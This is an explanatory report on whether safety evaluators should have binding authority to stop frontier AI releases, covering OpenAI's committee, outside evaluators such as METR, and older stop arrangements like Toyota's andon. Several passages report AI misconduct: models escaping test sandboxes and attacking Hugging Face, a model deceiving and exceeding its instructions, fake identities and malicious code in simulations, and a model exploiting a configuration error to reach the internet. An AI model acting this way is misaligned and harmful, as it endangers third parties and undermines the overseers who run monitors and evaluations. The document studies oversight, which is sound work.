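# Giving safety evaluators binding authority to stop frontier AI releases

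## What does it mean to let an evaluator stop a release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks". This breadth makes them hard to check. A model that drafts letters can usually also write software and answer questions about virology, and its developers do not know beforehand everything it will be able to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Release means making a model available outside the company, as opposed to internal use by the company's own staff.

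Evaluators are the people who run safety tests on AI models. Some work for the company developing the model, and others work for outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four such organisations as pilot assessors. In most companies, evaluators can recommend against a release, but executives decide. Stop authority would give evaluators the power to prevent or pause a release. A stop is binding if the company's management cannot lift it on its own.

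Three older arrangements give some idea of how the power to stop a release works in practice: the andon system on Toyota's production lines, the U.S. State Department's Dissent Channel, and the committees that monitor clinical trials. None is a full binding veto, so none is a direct precedent for one.

### What evaluators test

Most testing concentrates on a few severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of harm, it describes capability thresholds, which are abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in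 biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

The biological tests cover the process of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Evaluators check whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures and operate tools, for example to order ingredients online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide its capabilities. They run automated tests first, and the company decides beforehand what score on each test counts as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, evaluators can use slower methods such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. They test the safeguards separately, to see whether users can get around refusals and whether monitoring catches those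 who do.

Evaluations rarely produce a decisive number. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways of drawing them out. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An evaluator who wants to stop a release will usually be defending a judgement against colleagues who can read the same results differently.

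### How a release decision is normally made

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use thresholds to rule out releasing a model that reaches them, while others use them to decide which extra safeguards a model needs before release.

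OpenAI takes the latter approach. Staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or concludes that it needs more evidence to tell. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on each way the harm could come about, the safeguards against it, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

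Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group is weaker than its place in this sequence might suggest. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so some of this may change.

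Test results can still hold up a release under such a system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated as meeting the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. But OpenAI wrote the rule that produced this result, and it decides when the safeguards are good enough.

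Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often give their most advanced systems to their own staff first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about how they decide on public releases. An evaluator with authority only over releases could not stop this internal use.

### Five powers that people confuse

The weakest power an evaluator can have is to advise against releasing a model. The executive may reject that advice without giving a reason.

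When an evaluator can demand a written answer, the executive still makes the decision but has to explain it, which also creates a record. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, gives an example from Sweden. Before parliament votes on a bill, a council of senior judges publishes its opinion on whether the law would be legally sound. The judges cannot block the bill, but a government that goes ahead despite their objections has to do so publicly.

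An evaluator with the power to delay can hold a release for a fixed time or until the company has met some condition. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a board committee with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This comes close to a power to stop the release if the committee decides when the concerns are resolved, but if management decides, the delay ends when management is satisfied. Because companies replace their models quickly, a delay of several months can also leave a model with little commercial value when it is released.

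The power to stop a release until someone else lifts the stop is different in kind, because the person who wants to go ahead can no longer just wait out the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues mean this power when they ask who inside a company can say no: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it." They compare it to the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. Whether the stop is binding depends on who can lift it. It isn't binding if an evaluator halts a release on Monday and the chief executive can lift the halt on Tuesday.

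Permanent refusal is the strongest power and probably the least useful for AI. A company can retrain a model or add safeguards and argue that the result is a new product, so a permanent ban would need a rule for deciding when two models are the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal for the company.

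### How to describe a stop power

The rules for any of the five powers also need to specify who may use it. If every tester can stop a release, the person who notices a fault can act at once, but the company will face more mistaken stops than if a committee had to agree. The rules also need to specify what evidence is required, which could be a suspicion, a written argument or a test score beyond an agreed limit. Finally, they need to set how long a stop lasts and which person or body can lift it.

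What happens when no one decides may matter more than any of these. At OpenAI, silence from the advisory group does not block a release. If every release instead required an evaluator's signature, the evaluator would have strong power to stop one, because they could block it by not signing, without announcing a decision. The people who wanted to launch would then have to press for one.

The last feature is what an override requires of the person who makes it. An override is a decision by someone higher up to go ahead despite a stop or a recommendation to stop. It may require nothing more than the decision itself, or a named executive may have to give reasons that others will read. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish a record of every override, with the name and the reason. A formal stop has little force if a manager can lift it quietly, and a recommendation can bind in practice if overriding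 it is burdensome enough.

### False stops and missed stops

Anyone with the power to stop a release can make two kinds of error. A false stop halts a release that was safe enough to go ahead, and a missed stop allows one that should have been halted. Stricter thresholds reduce missed stops but increase false ones, and looser thresholds do the opposite. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error.

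A little arithmetic shows what the choice turns on. Let *p* be the probability that a release would cause serious harm, *M* the cost of a missed stop and *F* the cost of a false one. Going ahead has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping is therefore the cheaper course whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed stop and a false stop are equally bad, an evaluator should stop a release only when harm is more likely than not. If a missed stop is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance of harm is enough. Two people can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about the release because they weigh the two errors differently. *F* also grows with the length of the stop, so weak evidence can justify a stop of an hour, but a stop of six months needs a much stronger case.

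OpenAI has already treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. With this policy, it accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. But a false alarm here normally leads to extra safeguards, which are less of a burden than a cancelled launch.

Mistaken stops and missed stops are both hard to count afterwards. When a company shelves a model, nobody finds out whether the release would have been harmless, although the lost revenue is clear. A missed stop may come to light only if harm follows and someone traces it back to the model. This is one reason to record decisions not to intervene as well as stops, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend.

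### Three older arrangements

Andon is Toyota's signalling system. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. The stop is usually short and local. Rosenbacke and colleagues repeat a popular version that exaggerates this, in which any worker can "stop the whole factory".

The State Department's Dissent Channel lets staff formally object to a policy and receive a reply from senior officials. It does not give them the power to suspend the policy, either before or after the reply.

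A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of independent experts who monitor a clinical trial while it is running. They see the unblinded interim results, which show how patients on each treatment are doing, while the people running the trial normally do not. The committee may consider stopping the trial when the results cross a stopping boundary, a level of statistical evidence that the trial's designers set in advance. Formally, it only makes a recommendation to the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial), but sponsors usually follow it.

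| | Andon | Dissent Channel | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power it gives | A brief stop | A written answer | Advice that usually prevails |
| Who may use it | Any worker on the line | State Department staff | A few independent experts, acting together |
| Evidence needed | A problem the worker sees or suspects | A written argument about policy | Unblinded interim results, often read against a stopping boundary |
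| How long it lasts | Usually minutes or less | No stop takes place | Ending a trial is usually final; a pause lasts until the sponsor resumes |
| Who can lift it | The team leader, once the problem is under control | No one needs to | The sponsor, which can decline the advice |
| If no one decides | The line stops | The policy continues | The trial normally continues as planned |
| Cost of an override | Little; clearing calls is part of the team leader's job | Officials owe the dissenter a reply | The sponsor may have to justify itself to regulators and ethics boards |

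In all three arrangements, someone responsible for the work can let it continue. The team leader can restart the line, senior officials can keep the policy, and the sponsor can continue the trial. Only andon stops the work when nobody responds, and a stop there costs little and is easy to undo.

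## Who can stop a frontier release today, and has anyone done it?

At least two bodies now have written authority to stop a frontier release over the objections of the developer's management. They are a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board and, only in the EU market, the European Commission. The chair of OpenAI's committee has testified that it formally requested delays twice. The best-known stop of 2026, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, was the company's own decision. Outside evaluators gained much more access to the companies during the year, but no power over releases.

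### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees release decisions, can halt a release it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune described the committee as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Its concerns include weapons, cyberattacks, and chatbots so badly designed that they harm users' mental health.

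The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and allowed it in return for commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee remains part of the nonprofit, which controls the company, and oversees safety practices in development and deployment. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

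OpenAI has also committed that its directors will consider only its mission on safety and security questions, and not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who follows this rule leaves lost revenue out of *F*, the loss from a false stop, and so should be willing to stop a release at a lower probability of harm.

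On paper, this is close to a binding stop, since management cannot lift it alone. *Not For Private Gain*, a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, published a detailed review of the agreements in September. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval or whether the full board could overrule the committee.

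It is also unclear whether a release could go ahead if the committee did nothing. The Delaware list reads like a power to intervene, which would let the release proceed unless the committee acted, while a right of approval suggests that the release would have to wait for the committee's consent.

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Hayden Field reported the same testimony in The Verge. Kolter added that the committee's frequent requests for more information before its final review had also delayed models, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

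So the committee has used its influence to delay releases. But Kolter spoke of requests, although the agreements allow the committee to impose requirements, and OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made those requests. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays management was willing to accept. Binding power is meant for cases where executives are determined to release a model, and the testimony includes no case in which the committee stopped such a release.

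There are also reasons to doubt that the committee could win such a fight. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one by September. It had added two directors to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards have to protect the nonprofit's mission when they consider a halt, while also serving on the board of the company that would bear the cost.

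Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently from the attorneys general. He testified at the same trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. Still, it fits poorly with an agreement that gives a nonprofit committee the final say on unsafe releases.

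The power to stop also depends on staff recognising the danger, as events at OpenAI in summer 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

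This was a missed chance to stop tests rather than a release, so a power that begins when a company proposes to launch a model would have come too late. The committee's authority does cover development, so it could perhaps have demanded a halt to the tests if it had been told about them. It is not publicly known whether it was. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive, along with additional safety information given to them, but this helps only if staff have recognised the problem and reported it to their superiors.

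### Who decides at other developers

At other large developers, management or a body it sets up makes the decision. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to report that decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The trust could not veto a release, but it had indirect influence through the directors it chose. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

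Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, left the decision to release a model to an "appropriate" governance body inside the company. Before general release, staff would write a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the body would judge whether it was adequate. Meta's February 2025 framework gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

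These bodies can all reject a release. Some may do so often without the public knowing, because a model that is never released usually leaves no public record. But none of these policies gave the people who ran the tests, or anyone outside the company, the right to hold a release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back its Astra models twice in 2026, for different reasons. In early August, after internal evaluations of the first model, the company said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, added the Hugging Face incident as a second reason for concern. The company restarted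 its largest training run ten days later, and by late September it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The first delay followed a written rule about what a model can do, while the second concerned how a model behaves. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

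A model that exceeds its instructions is harder to correct if it also conceals what it did. It is harder for outsiders to judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, because the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework describe dangerous abilities rather than deception.

OpenAI presented the decision not to release Astra 6.1 as its own. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had "chosen not to release" the model, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral". No law or outside evaluator compelled it. The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved, but OpenAI did not announce the decision as the committee's order. As far as the public record shows, the executives who shelved the model could have reversed the decision at any time.

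The episode is nonetheless decent evidence that safety tests can stop a launch without a binding veto. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, when some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts that OpenAI staged it to excite investors, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He gives the company credit but still objects to letting companies make this decision themselves. A company has a strong financial reason to keep the best model on the market, and a rival that is behind has a reason to release while the leader waits. One good decision by OpenAI is little evidence of what Google, Meta or OpenAI itself will do next time.

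OpenAI's bar for stopping a release is also open to question. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated tasks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. An outside evaluator with the authority to stop releases might have held this model too. Nobody can yet say whether that would have been a false stop or one that OpenAI should have made itself.

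OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. It released a repaired version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, within about two months of management withdrawing the earlier one. The company itself decided that the repair was good enough.

OpenAI described its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model now passes through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

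OpenAI has also built stops into its research systems. If a model in training reaches the internet, monitors alert security staff and the work pauses automatically. A system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. If Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models stops too. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught one exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Like andon, these mechanisms stop the work before people debate whether it should continue. But OpenAI operates them all and decides when the work resumes.

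### What outside evaluators are allowed to do

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with access similar to that of a company's own staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting a team of such evaluators. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, the nonprofit whose survey of safety policies appeared earlier. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

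*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms in more detail. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

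Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the four pilot assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

None of these arrangements lets an evaluator hold a release. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority, because they report to a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".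 The detailed terms that appeared a month later cover access and publication and do not resolve this objection. The right to publish still has some value without a veto, because withdrawing it would be public and Anthropic would have to explain why.

METR has used that right to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

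METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. An evaluator with stop authority might have had grounds to act on that disagreement, or at least to demand an answer before the next release. METR could only publish its view, and did so months after 15 July.

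Even the power to publish was more limited than it looked. On the same day, METR released a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up research at the company. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

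METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment. That right is much broader than the narrow categories in the terms announced in October. Readers of METR's future reports will need to know which rule applied.

Anthropic said it removed the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. The chair of a House of Commons committee then wrote to the company about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland repeated this reason and added that the information was commercially sensitive (White, 2026). She refused to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

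Anthropic's argument has some merit. METR had found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. A detailed account of how that happened could help rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and nobody outside the arrangement can check how much of the material was dangerous to share and how much was only commercially valuable. The public has to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR is probably trustworthy, but an evaluator that can only publicize its findings loses much of its leverage when the company can redact the evidence.

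### What governments can do under existing law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It does not give the state any power to approve a model or block its release. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

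Its main effect on stop authority is indirect. California can penalise a company that promises in its framework to halt under certain conditions and then goes ahead anyway. But the company writes the promise itself. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document, leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical threshold. That commitment remains in the Preparedness Framework. The compliance document also says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside parties. A $1 million fine is small compared with the revenue from a frontier model, so the publicity and the legal risk probably matter more than the money.

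A court could go further. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, the company's agents escaped their testing environments. EconoTimes reported that the state wants an order requiring safeguards. Management could not lift such an order on its own. But lawsuits are slow, which makes them poorly suited to stopping an imminent release. This one began months after the Hugging Face attack.

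The European Union has the strongest formal power. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and request that the company add safeguards. Where necessary, it can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

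The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. A company does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission has to build a case for stopping it, and will often begin a structured dialogue with the company first. Its measures apply only to the EU market. A developer that withdrew a model in Europe could still sell it elsewhere and use it internally. A restriction in Europe might still change what a company does worldwide, because the market is large and most companies would rather not maintain separate products, but the law does not require this.

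In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would also give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Early access lets officials find a problem before the public does, but it gives them no right to hold the model until the company has fixed it.

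Officials can still ask a company to stop or slow a release. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported in June that the administration had made such a request because of security concerns. A company that wants government contracts and friendly regulators may give a request like this a good deal of weight, so an informal stop is possible without any statute. But an informal stop has no standard of evidence, time limit or procedure for lifting it. The government may also depend on the company to tell it that there is anything to stop. When OpenAI slowed its first Astra model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

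## How does Toyota's andon system stop a production line?

A worker pulls Toyota's andon cord to call for help. One section of the line stops only if the problem isn't fixed before a short countdown ends, and the rest of the factory keeps running for at least a few minutes after that.

Toyota has helped to spread the more dramatic story, in which any worker's pull on the cord halts everything. Toyota UK's *Andon*, a guide for the public, says that a pull "automatically halts production". A reader asked how this fitted with the Kentucky plant's description of the cord as an alert. Toyota replied that both descriptions were essentially correct, since an unresolved problem does end in a stop.

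The andon system rests on a principle Toyota calls *jidoka*. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped when a thread broke, which kept it from weaving faulty cloth. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, the management consultant Mark Graban traces the first andon to an engine machining line, probably in the 1950s. Workers there pressed a button, and some Toyota plants have since replaced their cords with buttons.

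### From the pull to the stop

Cars move steadily along the line, and each worker does the same job on every car within a set time, called the cycle. A "fixed position" on the line marks where the job should be complete.

When a worker pulls the cord, a yellow light comes on, a tune plays, and the worker's station number lights up on a board above the line. The team leader hurries to the station while the car keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the fixed position, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise the light turns red and the line stops there. The time between the pull and the stop is roughly 5 to 30 seconds, according to Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's handbook on Toyota's methods, as summarised by Graban in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*.

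Suppose that the cycle lasts 60 seconds and a worker finds at second 20 that a bolt will not go in. Pulling the cord then leaves 40 seconds to fix the problem before the section stops. The team leader arrives at second 30, sees that the bolt is faulty, fits another and pulls the cord again at second 50, so the line keeps moving. But if the thread in the car body is damaged and the repair takes until second 120, the section stops at second 60 for a minute and loses about one car's worth of work. If the worker had noticed the bolt at second 55, the leader would have had only five seconds to fix it, and the section would almost certainly have stopped.

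Toyota had several reasons for not stopping the line immediately. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System*, workers were reluctant to pull a cord that would immediately stop everyone, and many problems were small enough to fix within the cycle. An immediate stop would also interrupt other workers mid-job, and people make mistakes when they resume.

The worker therefore has less power than the popular story suggests, and the team leader has more. The worker can force someone to look at the problem within seconds, and the line stops if nobody comes, but a leader who comes can cancel the stop. Leaders sometimes let a car continue with a known fault. Graban, who visited Toyota's plants in Japan in 2012, reports in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* that they weigh the costs case by case rather than treating "never pass a defect" as an absolute rule.

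When a segment of the line stops, small buffers of cars let its neighbours keep working. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line consists of straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, with a buffer at each turn. If three cars are waiting in the buffer after the stopped segment, the next segment can work for another three minutes in the example above. The buffers hold no more than about ten minutes' work in total, so a long stop will spread to other segments and can eventually halt the whole factory.

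The team leader clears the signal once the problem is under control, and an alarm warns everyone that the segment is about to move. The restart adds to the delay. Liker and Meier compare it to traffic at a green light, where the cars set off one after another and take time to get back up to speed.

Leaders are also responsible for following up on calls. Takehiko Harada, whose book on the Toyota manager Taiichi Ohno is Graban's source for the early history, warned against giving leaders routine production work whenever the board was quiet, since a leader who is building cars arrives late when a worker calls. Harada wanted leaders to use the quiet periods to find out why earlier calls had happened and prevent more of them. Otherwise, a plant can answer the same call quickly every day without removing its cause.

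### Why workers pull the cord

Pulling the andon cord has an immediate downside for the worker, because a lamp lights up with their station number and a supervisor comes over, perhaps for nothing. If the worker lets the car go by, the defect may surface much later, in another department or after a customer has bought the car, and nobody may ever trace it back. Graban argues in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* that most workers in most organisations would rationally keep quiet.

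Toyota encourages workers to pull the andon cord partly by making it a duty, so they do not have to justify a pull as a personal initiative. In *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture* (2009), John Shook, an American who worked at Toyota's headquarters in the 1980s, recalls General Motors managers asking whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line. Toyota's people answered that they meant to give them "the obligation to stop whenever they find a problem".

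In return, management promises that help will come within the job cycle. Keeping this promise to a couple of thousand workers, each on a cycle of about a minute, takes a lot of staff. Graban counted roughly one team leader for every eight workers. Liker and Meier advise companies to have leaders who can respond before letting workers stop the line, because too many unanswered calls would overwhelm the system.

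In 1995, at a Detroit-area plant without that support, Shook saw a worker attach the wrong part to a car and notice the mistake as the car moved away. The nearest stop button was about 30 paces away and would have shut down the entire line at once. The worker did nothing. Shook thought he would probably not have liked the "help" that pressing the button would have brought.

A mistaken pull also does the company little harm. In the bolt example, it would at worst have lost a minute's work on one segment, and if the leader confirms in time that nothing is wrong, no work is lost. Toyota can therefore ask workers to pull when they only suspect a problem.

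A missed defect costs more the later someone finds it. Workers at the end of the line can replace a faulty steering wheel fairly easily, but a bad wiring harness may be deep inside the car by then. Graban's guide in Japan described a serious case as a choice between losing $1 million now by stopping and $10 million later by carrying on. On those figures, stopping saves money on average if the chance of a real defect is above about one in ten. An ordinary stop costs far less than $1 million, so a much weaker suspicion can justify it.

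### How often the line stops

Published counts of andon pulls differ widely, even for the same plant. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) quotes a BBC article that put the number at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, at about 2,000 a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, takes a figure of 5,000 a day from the plant's own virtual tour, at an output of 2,000 vehicles a day, or two and a half pulls per vehicle. If output was similar when the BBC reported, its figure would mean about one pull for every five vehicles. The two counts may come from different years or cover different kinds of call.

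Both figures are counts of calls for help, and neither source gives the number of stops. Graban saw frequent calls and one stop during his visit, and he warns against treating this as a rate. In Liker and Meier's account, leaders also resolve most problems before the line stops. Stops are probably much rarer than pulls, but these figures don't give a ratio. They also don't show what share of pulls were mistaken, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms Toyota tolerates for each defect it catches.

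### The same workers under a new system

The best-known evidence for Toyota's methods comes from Fremont, California. General Motors closed its plant there in 1982. Toyota and GM reopened it as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), with Toyota running daily operations. Production began in December 1984. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that 99 percent of the first production workers had worked at the old plant and that the factory had changed little apart from a new stamping plant.

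Toyota had doubts about giving these workers the cord. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled "heavy arguments" inside the company: "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest." The old plant had a terrible record of strikes, and on a typical day more than a fifth of the workforce was absent.

Within two years, NUMMI was almost twice as productive as GM-Fremont had been in its best years, and 40 percent more productive than a typical GM assembly plant. Productivity could hardly have risen so much if workers had been using the cord to rest. NUMMI's quality was the highest of any car plant in the country, and absence fell below 3 percent. Adler and colleagues report about 50 formal grievances a year at first, roughly as many as the union had filed every two weeks at the old plant. An earlier study, *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992), gives a lower figure of about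 30 in the first four years.

Shook considers the andon the best example of how NUMMI's culture changed. He helped design the training, so he was not a neutral observer, though he is open about his role. Toyota also changed much more than the cord. Workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while a typical American car worker rarely got as many as 40 in the first year. They rotated between jobs and helped write the detailed instructions for each one. The car they built was a variant of Toyota's Corolla.

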